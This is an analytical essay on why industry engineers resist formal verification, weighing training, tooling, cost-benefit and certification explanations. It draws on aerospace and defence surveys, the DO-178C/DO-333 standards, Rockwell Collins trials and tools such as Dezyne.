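People who blame a lack of training say that engineers learn to think in examples, while a proof requires them to think about every case at once. For example, to test a function that computes the outdoor robot's stopping distance from its speed and braking rate, an engineer picks a few inputs and checks the answers, such as 12 metres at 10 metres a second and 3.5 metres at 5. To prove the function correct, she has to state what must be true of the answer for every permitted input, so she also has to decide which inputs are permitted. The braking rate must not be zero, for instance, because the function divides by it, but she could write her tests without stating that. On this view, engineers avoid the tools because nobody has taught them to write such statements.

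Others blame the tools, which they say are slow, give poor explanations of failures, do not integrate with the software that engineers already use, and are often not professionally maintained. Better-trained engineers would run into the same problems.

It is also possible that the engineers are right. Let C be the cost of a proof, p the chance that it reveals a serious fault that testing would miss, and L the loss that the fault would cause. If finding faults is the only benefit, the proof is worth doing when

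p × L > C

Suppose a proof takes 100 hours and has a 2 per cent chance of preventing a fault. It is worth doing only if the fault would cause damage equivalent to more than 5,000 hours of work. A fault in an aircraft's flight controls could easily cause that much damage, but one in a program that prints stock lists could not.

The three explanations overlap, since training and better tools both lower the cost of using formal methods. If training is the main obstacle, engineers who have had it should use the methods freely, but if cost is the main obstacle, even well-trained engineers with good tools will use them only where a fault would be very expensive.

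### Interviews in US aerospace

The US Air Force Research Laboratory funded *Study on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* (Davis, 2013), which examined these barriers in aerospace through interviews with 31 people at nine organisations, including NASA, the FAA, Boeing and Lockheed Martin. Fourteen were experts in formal methods, nine were novices, five were users and three managed users.

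Respondents made 120 comments in answer to an open question about barriers to using formal methods. Education was the most common topic, with 27 comments from 20 people. Seven of these comments were requests for general education about formal methods, six for more experts and six for training in how to apply the analysis. Tools were the next most common topic, followed by the "industrial environment", which meant staff changes, contracts and schedules. Five people said that the tools were not user-friendly, and three of them named no other barrier. In seven comments, respondents said that decision makers saw no advantage in formal methods over testing, and in five, that formal methods cost too much or carried too much risk.

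Novices raised education slightly more often per person than experts did, with ten comments from nine people compared with 12 from 14. They were less concerned about tools and more concerned about misconceptions, a category that included scepticism left over from past failures. Their lower concern about tools doesn't mean the tools suit beginners, because people who have never used a tool have little to say about its faults. Short summaries of the study, published as *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*, mention that some interviewees knew of formal methods but had never used them.

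Most of the barriers that Davis lists as unique to US aerospace concern certification. According to four comments, formal methods earned no certification credit, meaning that regulators did not accept a proof in place of other required evidence. Three comments described the authorities as reluctant to change, and three were requests for training in how to evaluate formal evidence. There was also doubt about whether a certification based on formal analysis would stand up in court. Without certification credit, an engineer who produces a proof may still have to run all the usual tests, so the proof only adds to her work.

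Eighteen of the 31 interviewees, or 58 per cent, said that their organisation's use of formal methods had grown in the previous five years. Eight saw no change, though three of those said that there was little or no use, and two reported a decline. But the sample was small, and Davis's team had chosen people and organisations for their known interest in or experience with formal methods. Eleven of the 31 worked at Rockwell Collins, Davis's own employer. The result therefore cannot be generalised to the aerospace industry, let alone to engineers who have no interest in formal methods.

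### Surveys of professionals and experts

*Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (Gleirscher and Marmsoler, 2020) reports a later, larger survey. Its online questionnaire, advertised in professional groups and on mailing lists between August 2017 and March 2019, received 216 responses, about half from people who had used formal methods in engineering practice.

Respondents intended to use formal methods more in almost every field listed. Thirty-six had not yet applied them in any field, and only ten of those had no plans to do so. Respondents rated seven obstacles as no issue, a moderate challenge or a tough one, and they rated scalability the toughest, followed by skills and education. Gleirscher and Marmsoler conclude that professionals regard formal methods as useful but not easy to use.

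Gleirscher and Marmsoler inferred the usefulness of formal methods from people's intention to use them, and ease of use from the ratings of obstacles, without asking about either directly. Because the list contained only obstacles, respondents had little chance to say that something was easy. Gleirscher and Marmsoler also estimate that only 1 to 2 per cent of the people they reached replied, and those who did were probably more interested in formal methods than the rest.

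The differences between groups of respondents are more useful for comparing the explanations. Those with more than three years' experience called the obstacles tough more often than newcomers did, especially scalability. Those who planned to use formal methods less named poor tools as their top obstacle. They also rated it highly difficult to relate a proof about a model to the real system, which is the critics' objection to proofs about autonomous machines.

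In Gleirscher and Marmsoler's survey, users of model checking were the most likely to find scalability tough, as one would expect from state explosion. They were less worried about keeping results up to date when a system changes, possibly because they can simply rerun the checker.

Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020), in *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, put the question to specialists. They invited 170 and received answers from 130, including Emerson and Sifakis, two of the founders of model checking. Each expert could choose up to 12 reasons from a list to explain why industry did not use formal methods more widely:

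- Engineers lack proper training (71.5 per cent).
- Academic tools have limitations and no professional maintenance (66.9 per cent).
- Formal methods are not properly integrated into industrial design (66.9 per cent).
- The learning curve is steep (63.8 per cent).
- Developers are reluctant to change how they work (62.3 per cent).
- Formal methods cost too much, with no perceived immediate added value (26.9 per cent).

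On this evidence, cost looks like a minor factor, but about seven in ten of the experts surveyed by Garavel and colleagues believed that a company has to wait for formal methods to pay for themselves. Of the experts, 58.5 per cent expected a profit in the medium and long term, and 12.3 per cent in the long term only. Only 15.4 per cent said that formal methods pay for themselves immediately. An engineer with a deadline next month could agree with the majority and still decline to use the tools.

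Two thirds of the experts also agreed that most academic researchers in their field put too little effort into making software usable and robust. Many added that universities and funders reward new results, so a researcher gets little credit for maintaining a tool.

For the most recent of these studies, *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), Brugger, Denis and Müller interviewed 30 practitioners for about an hour each and analysed 29 of the interviews. Deductive verification means proving that a program's code meets its specification, either with an interactive proof assistant or with a tool that builds the proof from the user's annotations. They distinguish it from model checking.

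Nineteen of the 29 said that verification requires a lot of expertise, which hinders adoption. Twelve mentioned the steep learning curve, and nine said that verification calls for a different way of thinking from ordinary programming. Thirteen found the tools immature. Sixteen raised the speed of automated tools, mostly as a problem. One was annoyed by any wait of more than ten seconds, because a proof usually takes many attempts.

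Ten of the 29 interviewees mentioned cost and benefit as a barrier. One called verification "ridiculously expensive", and another said that it does not yet make sense for most companies, except in specific cases. Twenty-two said that its usefulness depends on how critical the software is. These remarks are somewhat more credible because the interviewees had good reason to favour the method. Twenty-one worked in universities or the public sector, and 17 developed tools they used. But the counts include only what people mentioned, so the other 19 may also have found verification too expensive.

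| Study | How the researchers measured barriers | Training and mindset | Tools | Cost and benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis | Comments in answer to an open question | 27 of 120 | At least 15 of 120 | 5 on cost or risk, 7 on no visible advantage over testing |
| Gleirscher and Marmsoler | Ratings of seven obstacles | Second toughest | Top obstacle for people who planned less use | Not on the list, but several respondents added a lack of resources |
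| Garavel and colleagues | Choices from a list | 71.5% | 66.9% | 26.9% |
| Brugger and colleagues | Mentions in 29 interviews | 19 on expertise | 13 on immaturity | 10 |

Lack of training ranks first in three of the four studies and second in the other. Figures in different rows are not comparable because comments, ratings and ticks on a list measure different things. All four samples also lean towards people who already know formal methods, so those who say that engineers lack training are usually explaining other people's behaviour.

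### An untrained team at BAE Systems

*Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase* (Li, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when a team of skilled developers with no training in formal methods considered the tools. Li, Lam and colleagues work for the research branch of BAE Systems, an arms and aerospace company, and took part in PROVERS, a DARPA programme that tries to bring formal methods to ordinary developers. The team worked on safety-critical electronic warfare applications in C++, and already ran unit tests, which check small pieces of code, and commercial scanners on every change.

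The engineers made clear that they had little interest in tools that required learning a new specification or annotation language, so Li and colleagues excluded proof assistants from their search. They listed 13 tools and examined six of them more closely, along with Cppcheck, a conventional analyser, for comparison.

Most model checking was impractical for a different reason. The team had only a few models in SysML, a language for describing the design of a system, and Li and colleagues judged that writing the rest would take too much manual effort. They found no tool to generate SysML models from C++ code, so model checkers were "of limited use". NASA's engineers avoided this problem with Livingstone because its design already included a model that a program could translate. Not every model checker needs a separate model, though. ESBMC, one of the six tools, is a bounded model checker,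 which searches the possible runs of the code itself up to a set length.

The engineers did not want a new language but were curious about what annotations could do, so Li and colleagues tried two annotation tools. One of them, Frama-Clang, needed seven lines of annotation for a five-line loop that adds the numbers from 0 to 9. One line stated the property to prove, that the result is greater than zero. Others listed what the code may change or gave loop invariants, which are statements that stay true on every pass through the loop, such as "the counter is never above 10". As in the induction proof for the warehouse robot, somebody has to supply these facts.

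Li and colleagues found it frustrating to spell out why the loop ends, which any beginner can see. The loop also has no varying input and always returns 45, so a single run tests it completely, and the seven lines prove less than that run would show. The example is deliberately trivial, and annotations would be more useful on code with many possible inputs. But an engineer's first lesson with a tool often uses an example like this, and here annotating the code would take her more work than running it and tell her less.

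The other annotation tool, CN, required proof that no calculation could produce a number outside the range the computer can store. For a function that multiplies two whole numbers, this meant a separate check for each combination of positive and negative inputs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such rigour prevents real errors, and they expect that more people will be able to use annotation tools if software can write most of the annotations.

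The engineers had trouble with the vocabulary as well. Keywords such as "assigns" and "old" have no counterpart in common programming languages. The bigger difficulty was that the engineers thought in test cases rather than in conditions that hold for all inputs or in the areas of memory that a function may change. The team's documented requirements were also for whole systems, so someone would have had to work out what each function was supposed to guarantee before annotating it.

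The engineers were most interested in static analysers, which need no annotations. Together the tools produced more than 160,000 detections, the great majority from one analyser, IKOS. About 40,000 were in third-party library code, which the team could not easily change. Many indicated only that a fault might exist, so an engineer would have to read the code to check. At one minute per detection, checking them all would take one engineer about 67 working weeks, or 50 without the library code. Li and colleagues report that the tools detected flaws in the applications, but not how many of the 160,000 detections were real.

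They also ran five tools on a short program with several known bugs. The program could read and write outside its allotted memory, copied text without checking that it would fit, and failed to release memory it had finished with.

| Tool | Warnings | What they concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Cppcheck | 0 | – |
| Infer | 0 | – |
| ESBMC | 1 | The text-copying step |
| Clang analyser | 3 | The unsafe copy and unreleased memory |
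| IKOS | 17 | Mainly reads and writes outside permitted memory, but not the unreleased memory |

According to their documentation, all of these tools can detect at least some of these bugs. An engineer who had tried only Infer would have concluded that the program was clean. One small program is not enough to rank the tools, but the experiment shows why a newcomer might not know which one to trust.

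The engineers, who lacked formal-methods training, gave the cost-benefit explanation themselves. They said they would adopt a new tool only if it brought a clear benefit in time and cost. Li and colleagues stress that this feedback came from a single team and that they did not conduct an extensive user study. The feedback is also reported second-hand, by researchers whose job in the programme was to find out what would make the tools easier to adopt.

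### How well the explanations fit

Some of the trouble at BAE came from a lack of training. Engineers could learn what "old" means in a short course and how to reason about all inputs in a longer one. But even with that training, they would still have lacked system models, needed seven annotations and had 160,000 detections to sort through.

The surveys also indicate that training does not make the obstacles go away. Gleirscher and Marmsoler's more experienced respondents found them tougher than newcomers did, and Brugger's interviewees, most of whom had years of practice, still complained about speed, immature tools and cost. Training may still make people more willing to put up with these problems, because Gleirscher and Marmsoler also found that people with more experience of a technique had stronger intentions to use it. Their survey does not show whether experience created the enthusiasm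 or whether people who disliked a technique had given it up.

Poor tools explain more of what happened at BAE, and more of the complaints from people who planned to reduce their use of formal methods. But even with an excellent tool, somebody would still have to decide what the software should do and write it down precisely, which some of Brugger's interviewees found harder than the proof itself. Eleven of the 29 said that verification is feasible only when the requirements are well defined, or that it is of little use when they are not.

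The cost-benefit explanation fits the pattern of use best. Experts in Garavel's survey reported that chip design companies have used formal methods extensively for years. Chip designers presumably did not start out knowing more temporal logic than other engineers, but their employers had a reason to hire or train specialists because a fault in a manufactured chip is very expensive to correct. The lack of training elsewhere may therefore be partly a result of low expected benefits rather than an independent cause of resistance.

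This explanation has a weakness too, because almost any decision not to use a tool can be called sensible afterwards. Testing it would require measuring C, p and L on real projects, which none of these studies did. The engineers may also have relied on estimates they had never checked. Gleirscher and Marmsoler cite reports that the overhead of formal methods falls with repeated use, by up to a factor of ten after the first project. In the earlier example, a tenfold reduction would cut the proof from 100 hours to ten, and the proof would then be worthwhile even if the fault would waste only 500 hours. A team that judges the method by its first attempt could therefore reject something that would save time later.

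An engineer can also have good reason to reject a tool that would benefit her company. She would spend the 100 hours this month, but the savings would appear years later in somebody else's maintenance budget. Several of Garavel's experts said that the benefits of formal methods come late and are hard to quantify. Training would not change her incentives, and a better tool would change them only by reducing the hours.

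"Resistance" is too strong a word for much of this evidence. The BAE engineers were willing to look at annotations, and of the 36 people in Gleirscher and Marmsoler's sample who had never applied formal methods, 26 did not rule them out. Most of these people seem to resist doing extra work before they have seen a result. Researchers could learn more by watching engineers use a particular tool on their own projects. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023) moves in this direction by studying the difficulties that engineers on real automotive projects at Bosch have in finding inconsistent specifications.

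### Engineers who work with machine learning

None of the four surveys and interview studies looked separately at engineers who build learning-enabled components, and the BAE software was conventional. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), however, used a ten-question survey to ask developers, test managers, safety engineers and others about machine learning in safety-critical systems. The survey asked them to rate the challenges that academic papers describe and the feasibility of the proposed solutions, including formal methods. Such ratings can show whether practitioners consider formal methods a realistic option for learned components, but not whether training, better tools or lower costs would lead the same people to use them.

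Some of the reasons practitioners gave for resisting formal methods on conventional software probably apply more strongly to systems that learn. Requirements for perception are harder to define than those for ordinary code, and a model of a neural network trained on camera images is harder to write than the SysML models that BAE lacked. Twelve of Brugger's 29 interviewees raised the problem of maintaining proofs when code changes, and retraining makes that problem worse. These difficulties raise C, but L is also higher for a car or an aircraft than for most software, so the cost-benefit explanation alone does not predict whether engineers will find a proof worthwhile.

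Machine-learning engineers may also think about failure differently. They expect some test images to fail and work to reduce their share, whereas a conventional programmer who sees a test fail looks for the bug. A statement about every possible input is therefore further from their daily practice than it was for the BAE team. They may be more comfortable with a probabilistic model, because its inputs are error rates they already measure.

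## How certification, contracts and budgets affect adoption

An engineer may have the training and the tools for model checking and still not use it, because nobody rewards her for it. The regulator may require the usual tests anyway, the customer may not pay for a proof, and her manager may never see the money it saves. This institutional explanation is about who bears the costs and who gets the benefits already described.

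Certification credit changes the earlier calculation, in which a proof was worth doing if the expected loss it prevented, p × L, exceeded its cost, C. Let S be the cost of the other work that the regulator lets the team skip when it accepts the proof. The condition is then

p × L + S > C

Without credit for replacing tests, the earlier 100-hour proof, with its 2 per cent chance of preventing a fault, saves time on average only if the fault would add more than 5,000 hours of work. If the proof replaces 80 hours of tests, that threshold falls to 1,000 hours. If it replaces more than 100 hours of tests, it saves time even if it never finds a fault.

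### DO-178C and DO-333

Civil aviation has written rules for such credit. Developers usually show regulators that aircraft software is safe by following DO-178C, a standard the US body RTCA published in December 2011. It sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a failure could have. The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet, from 71 at level A to 26 at level D, and how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code.

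| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Required code coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every statement and decision outcome, and each condition shown to affect its decision by itself |
| B | Hazardous | Every statement and decision outcome |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | None |
| E | No effect on safety | None |

Suppose the warehouse robot may go only if the camera reads clear and the brakes are ready. Level B requires two tests, one in which the robot goes and one in which it stops. Level A requires three, in which the robot must go when both conditions are true, stop when only the camera condition is false, and stop when only the brake condition is false. The developer must also derive the tests from written requirements and trace the code back to those requirements.

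DO-333, the formal-methods supplement to DO-178C, lets developers use formal analysis, such as an exhaustive check, to meet many objectives they would otherwise meet with reviews or tests. They must justify the assumptions behind the analysis and show that the method is sound, meaning it never reports a property as proven when it may be false.

Model checking fits most easily at the design stage, where it can replace manual reviews of whether a design satisfies its requirements. Replacing tests of the finished program is harder because the developer must either analyse the compiled code, or analyse the source code and show that the compiler preserved the verified property. Test coverage can't be measured without tests, so DO-333 substitutes other evidence, such as showing that the proofs cover every requirement and that the program contains no unintended code. The developer must still run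 some tests on the actual computer.

Miller points out in *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* that developers must "qualify" a formal verification tool, which means giving the regulator evidence that it works, before they can use its results to meet DO-178C objectives. With a qualified tool, a model check could replace some of the design review for a rule like the robot's, but the saving, S, would be much smaller than the whole verification budget.

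### Learned components under the same rules

DO-178C assumes that people wrote the software from requirements, so a regulator learns little about a trained network by applying the standard's rules on traceability and code coverage. The FAA adds that engineers may be unable to identify a network's abnormal behaviour in advance, which undermines the usual analysis of how each part can fail and what the effects would be.

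DO-333 has the same problems. Proving that a network gives the same answer when pixels change slightly earns certification credit only if a requirement calls for that property. The requirement that matters, that the camera detects people, cannot be proved because it has no formal definition. The developer can still earn credit for the braking rule in the usual way because it is conventional code.

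The FAA suggests that new assurance methods may include criteria for choosing formal methods compatible with the "stochastic nature of AI". That phrase seems inconsistent with the agency's description of learned AI as fixed and deterministic. Criteria written for random behaviour could overlook neural network verifiers, which rely on the network being a fixed function.

### Where the aviation rules stand

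As of October 2026, there was no finished joint standard for getting a neural network approved for use in an aircraft. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards in the United States and Europe, set up a joint committee on the subject in 2019. The committee began with a gap analysis of how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used", in the words of SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*.

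The committee described its draft standard to the FAA in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). An SAE ballot that ended in April 2025 drew about 1,800 comments. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication for June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting reports, including one on reinforcement learning, are due in mid-2027.

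If the committee keeps to the 2025 draft, the standard will cover only components that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service, up to level C for airborne equipment. A network whose failure could by itself destroy an aircraft would need level A. However, aviation's system-level guidelines can allow a lower level for a part if an independent part protects against its failures. A level C learned controller protected by a level A monitor might therefore qualify, which would give developers more reason to verify the monitor than the network.

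SAE International and EUROCAE equate safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and accepted error rates. Developers will meet such a requirement more easily with measured error rates than with proofs. A probabilistic model checker could still use those rates to calculate the risk to the whole aircraft.

The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI, because they require only that equipment perform its intended function and that the designer reduce the effects of failures to an acceptable level. But there is no agreed way to show that a learned system meets these requirements. For now, the agency works with companies through issue papers tailored to each project, and wants to gain experience on lower-risk aircraft first. It acknowledges that uncertainty about acceptable methods is a barrier to market adoption. A company that wants certification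 credit for a proof has to negotiate for it without knowing whether it will succeed. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still recommends developing standards and certification processes specific to AI.

In Europe, EASA published a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. EASA (2026) lists the first proposal and the draft guidance it put out for comment in June among its recent work, but no second proposal. The first proposal calls for robustness testing, representative data and monitoring in service,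 and does not single out formal proofs.

*Formal Methods From Academia to Practice A Travel Guide*, by Huisman, Gurov and Malkis, reports that the automotive standard ISO 26262 recommends formal verification for its two strictest safety levels but does not strictly enforce it. Some suppliers use formal methods on parts of their software anyway.

### Testing autonomous systems for defence

A military customer can write its own rules for the evidence it will accept. In 2018, the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the US government, reviewed work on testing autonomous systems. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018), in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, list ten challenges for testers. Several concern the organisation of a project as much as its technology:

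- Developers usually settle the details of how operators will use a system, and how to train them, long after the basic design. An autonomous system makes some of the operator's decisions, so testers have to examine those details much earlier.
- Testers have traditionally relied on operators' training and common sense to keep a trial safe. An autonomous weapon may still contain major bugs when it reaches the test range.
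- Testers normally judge a system as it is today. If it goes on learning after delivery, they also have to predict what it will become.
- Training data need verification and validation of their own, much as simulations do.

Haugh and colleagues found that academic research relevant to defence was concentrated on formal methods. They consider these methods suitable for proving, for example, that a weapon cannot fire while its turret is still rotating. However, the methods work only on systems up to a certain size and cannot establish every desired property, and any change to the system may invalidate the proof. Their other suggestions include adversarial testing, which searches for situations where a system performs badly, and monitors that intervene during operation.

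Testing could become a barrier to bringing AI into service unless new approaches emerge, and the Defense Department may need new organisations and processes as well as new tools. A programme manager who follows only the established test process has little reason to pay for a proof that the process doesn't require anyone to read.

The department's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires rigorous verification and validation and realistic testing, but the version issued in January 2023 does not require formal proofs. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office that oversees operational testing of major weapons, leaving 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. With fewer staff, the office might welcome evidence that reduces the need for trials, but it would have fewer people to judge whether an unfamiliar proof should count as evidence.

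### A saving that nobody can measure

In *Formal Methods at Scale*, Ray Richards of DARPA puts the cost of a flaw in a fielded system at 300 to 1,000 times the cost of finding it at the earliest point in the design. Early proofs are still hard to budget for, even though this ratio seems to justify them, because a manager cannot tell how much any particular proof has saved.

Suppose a model check reveals a flaw that takes an hour to repair. Without the check, a tester might have found the flaw a month later, when it would have taken ten hours to deal with, or it might have reached the field and taken 1,000. The check saved either nine hours or 999, minus the time spent on the check. Nobody can find out which, because the flaw was repaired first, but the hours spent on the check are recorded in the accounts.

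Defence contracts make the problem worse. The government pays for development, then lets the manufacturer sell the finished systems to the military at a reasonable profit. According to Richards, a better design method can therefore earn a return only during development. If a proof prevents a repair ten years later, the company that paid for the proof may gain nothing.

Richards counts tools, support contracts, new engineering processes and staff training among the costs of adoption, and says the return must exceed what a company could earn from other investments, such as developing a new capability. Companies may also see overhauling their existing processes as very risky, because those processes help them win contracts.

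Formal methods have made progress in defence where someone can count the hours saved. Richards gives the example of generating test cases from a design specification. The company produces the tests with less labour, and it needs no new kind of certification credit because these are the tests its certification process already requires. But it loses much of the benefit of formal methods, because the tests, unlike a proof, do not cover every case.

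In *Assuring Autonomy for Defense Systems*, Redfield of the US Naval Research Laboratory explains that military systems have a further disadvantage because they need greater certainty than most commercial robots and the cost is spread over fewer of them. Redfield also expects them to change more often than industrial robots, and wants cheaper and faster ways to verify the changes. Suppose verifying a system takes 1,000 hours and the developer has to start again after each of four updates. The total is 5,000 hours, which is 500 per vehicle for a fleet of ten but only five per vehicle for a fleet of 1,000. If checking each update took 50 hours instead, the total would fall to 1,200 hours.

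### Twenty years of trials at Rockwell Collins

The avionics company Rockwell Collins has unusually good evidence on what formal methods cost and find. Miller, who worked there, describes a series of trials that began in the early 1990s, all involving conventional hardware or software.

| System | Method | Errors found | Effort or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAMP5 processor | Theorem proving | 2, plus 2 planted as a test | 308 hours per instruction |
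| AAMP-FV processor | Theorem proving | Not reported | 38 hours per instruction |
| Flight control modes (FCS 5000) | Model checking | 17, plus 9 found in other ways | Checks took seconds |
| Cockpit display manager | Model checking | 98 | 563 properties checked |
| Redundancy logic of an unmanned aircraft | Model checking | 12 | Testers spent almost half as much time again and found none |
| Control-surface commands of a similar aircraft | Model checking | 5 | Required approximations |

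Engineers on the flight control project judged that testing and inspection could have missed 13 of the 17 errors and would probably have missed another. Scale did not prevent model checking of the display manager. Its five components had up to 1.5 × 10³⁷ reachable states, but they used only yes/no values and short lists of options, which suit a symbolic model checker.

The comparison with testing is less decisive than the 12-to-0 score makes it look. Three of the 12 errors were requirements that the programmers had not yet implemented, two led to changes in the requirements and one was redundant. Lockheed Martin, which had developed the software, judged the other six too minor to affect flight safety. Miller also acknowledges that the testing was not comprehensive.

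Experience explains only part of the eightfold fall in hours per instruction from the AAMP5 to the AAMP-FV. Rockwell Collins calculated the AAMP5 figure by dividing all 3,390 project hours by the 11 instructions it had proved correct, although the project had also written specifications for many others. The proofs alone took about 800 hours, or 73 per instruction. The AAMP-FV was also simpler, and its designers had planned for verification. Experience did help, according to Miller, because Rockwell Collins reused proof libraries and its designers had learned to write the specifications themselves.

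If costs fall this much after the first project, a company that budgets for one project at a time may never reach the cheaper ones that follow. NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory supported much of Rockwell Collins's work, and NASA paid for specialists from the research institute SRI to help with the AAMP5. Richards wants the government to fund such pilot projects, among other measures.

Miller believes that finding errors early saves many times what formal verification costs, but gives no measured savings. The trials show that model checking finds errors, but even a company with two decades of experience could not say what those errors would have cost.

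The last trial in the table also showed a technical limit. The software repeatedly manipulated a grid of decimal numbers, which the engineers had to convert to whole numbers before they could check it. The conversion lost precision, so the check could find errors but could not guarantee that none remained. Neural networks also compute with decimal numbers, on a much larger scale. The record therefore supports using model checking for an autonomous machine's modes and switching rules more than for its learned parts.

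### When a customer rewards proof

Another Rockwell Collins project supports the institutional explanation most clearly. The AAMP7G processor can run programs of different secrecy levels side by side. To sell it for that purpose, the company needed a security certificate, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) granted largely on the basis of a formal proof that data could not leak between the programs. Miller calls this probably the most expensive verification of all, but also one of the most important, because several later products depended on it. The proof used theorem proving rather than model checking, but the company paid for a formal method because the certificate opened a market.

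Altran UK, a software company, had similar technical success without changing its industry. One of its projects, described in Chapman's *Going Large with Formal Methods on iFACTS*, helps air-traffic controllers predict aircraft paths and detect conflicts. Their centre in southern England handles an average of 5,500 flights a day. *Formal verification* (White, Matthews and Chapman, 2017) reviews 20 years of such projects in safety and security. It reports that researchers had passed the techniques on to companies through training and partnerships, but the impact remained within an industrial niche and the wider software industry resisted adoption.

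Altran's experience counts against the idea that companies need only a few successful examples and some training to adopt the method. It does not show that regulators are to blame, because a company that makes ordinary business software may lose too little from a fault to justify a proof. Altran also sold this kind of work, so its staff had an interest in presenting the method as known to work.

Some companies adopt formal methods without a safety regulator to reward them. *Formal Methods in Industry*, by ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues, includes testimony from Amazon Web Services, where automated proofs about cloud systems help to win customers' trust, and from ASML, which model-checks the specified behaviour of its chip-making machines and generates code from the same models. Both companies own the product for years and suffer if it fails, so the savings go back to the budget that paid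 for the proof. This fits the institutional explanation if "institution" includes a company's own incentives. Ter Beek and colleagues put more weight on skills, saying that too few computer science graduates understand that they are responsible for providing evidence that software meets its requirements, or that testing alone can never provide enough.

### Why regulators hesitate

Regulators have good reasons not to automatically accept a proof in place of tests, because tests can reveal that the model behind the proof was wrong. For example, a proof that a vehicle will stop in time might assume dry-road braking, and a trial in the rain would expose the mistake. If the regulator has cancelled that trial because of the proof, the first evidence of the mistake may be an accident.

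This has happened with conventional software on a smaller scale. *The HACMS program*, an account of a DARPA project on secure software, warns that flaws in the models of real systems can invalidate a proof. It cites John Regehr's analysis of CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness. Regehr's group found the flaws by running randomly generated programs through the compiler. DO-333 guards against this kind of error by giving proofs only partial credit and still requiring some tests on the actual computer.

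A regulator must also be able to judge the proof. The NSA's review of the AAMP7G processor shows how much work that takes. The reviewers first checked that the theorem expressed the right security property. They then compared the model with the processor, accounting for every line of trusted microcode, the low-level instructions that control the chip, and reran the proof at their own site with a trusted copy of the theorem prover. Most of this review would not carry over to a neural network, because a reviewer cannot compare its weights line by line with a requirement.

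Few agencies have staff who can do this for AI. The FAA hired its chief scientific adviser for AI in June 2022 (FAA, 2024) and has since added several certification specialists with AI experience. EASA advises aviation authorities to ask what expertise and test evidence they need, and which parts of a case might require independent assessment. Companies can therefore see a regulator's shortage of skills as an institutional obstacle.

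### Telling institutions and skills apart

If institutions are the main obstacle, a change in rewards should increase the use of model checking even when engineers' training stays the same. Researchers could test this by counting how many avionics projects claimed certification credit for formal analysis before and after regulators began to accept DO-333. They would need to compare avionics with an industry whose rules did not change, because tools and computers improved over the same period.

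A trial could separate the causes better. Suppose a defence customer has 40 similar software projects and randomly assigns ten to each of four groups. The first group receives training in model checking, the second payment for accepted formal evidence, the third both, and the fourth neither. If eight teams use the method with payment alone and only two with training alone, institutions are the larger obstacle. The reverse result would suggest that lack of skills is the larger obstacle. If only the teams with both use it, either obstacle is enough to prevent adoption.

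The payment would have to be for evidence that an assessor accepts, because a team could otherwise collect it for proving something trivial. The customer should also record whether teams used the money to hire or train specialists. If they did, a lack of skills was a real obstacle, but one that the right incentive could remove.

Miller reports that engineers in the Rockwell Collins trials could use symbolic model checkers effectively after a couple of days of training with continued mentoring. By the end of the display project, the developers were checking their properties after every design change. These results suggest that a lack of skills was easy to remedy for design models of that kind. But the company had already spent years, with public support, building the software that translated its engineers' models, so the trials do not show what would happen in a company that received only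 the incentive.

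## Whether easier tools bring non-specialists to use them

If poor tools are the main reason engineers avoid formal methods, better tools should increase use without new training or rewards. If the main obstacle is a lack of training, engineers will still get stuck when they have to state what the system should do, however easy the tool is to use. If the main obstacle is time, use should rise only where a tool saves more hours than it takes.

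Tool builders hide the mathematics by translating an engineer's diagrams or ordinary-looking code into input for a model checker, accepting requirements in restricted English, or running proofs as part of the normal software build.

### Diagrams for a model checker

Many control engineers already draw statecharts, in which boxes stand for a machine's states and arrows for the events that move it between them. A statechart is close to the finite graph that a model checker needs. Armstrong's *Tools for Simple Yet Very High Consequence Controls* presents a compiler that translates statecharts into the input language of a checker such as NuSMV. For the warehouse robot, an engineer would draw Stop and Go and connect them with arrows labelled "clear" and "occupied". She would still have to supply the rule for how people move and the property to check.

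*Formal Methods Adoption in Industry* (Tyler, 2023) describes a small firm that developed and promoted formal-methods tools for public and government agencies. Many users had little or no experience with formal methods. The firm used a general-purpose design language for the models, built graphical tools to make designing easier, and applied automated model checking to the results. Tyler considers specialised languages and mathematical logic the main obstacles to adoption, and says that verification tools generally still need a specialist to guide them.

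An agency that buys from a small firm can ask the developer for that guidance, but a company that downloads a free tool may have nobody to ask, so it could get worse results from the same software. Tyler's account also comes from a supplier, so it is better evidence of what clients struggled with than of how many would have used the tools without help.

### Dezyne

Dezyne, a tool from the Dutch company Verum, hides the model checker inside a programming language. Programmers write components in something close to ordinary code. Each component has an interface, which lists the messages it accepts and the behaviour that other components may expect. Dezyne translates the components and interfaces into mCRL2, a mathematical notation for communicating processes, checks them, and generates C or C++ code for the finished product.

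Chiari, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check on Formal Methods in Industry*, give a cruise control as an example. The programmer marks as "illegal" any situation in which the throttle regulator is active while the driver is pressing a pedal. Within seconds, Dezyne proves that the situation cannot arise. In temporal logic, the property is

G ¬(ThrottleActive ∧ PedalPressed)

which has the same form as the warehouse robot's safety rule, but the programmer never sees the formula.

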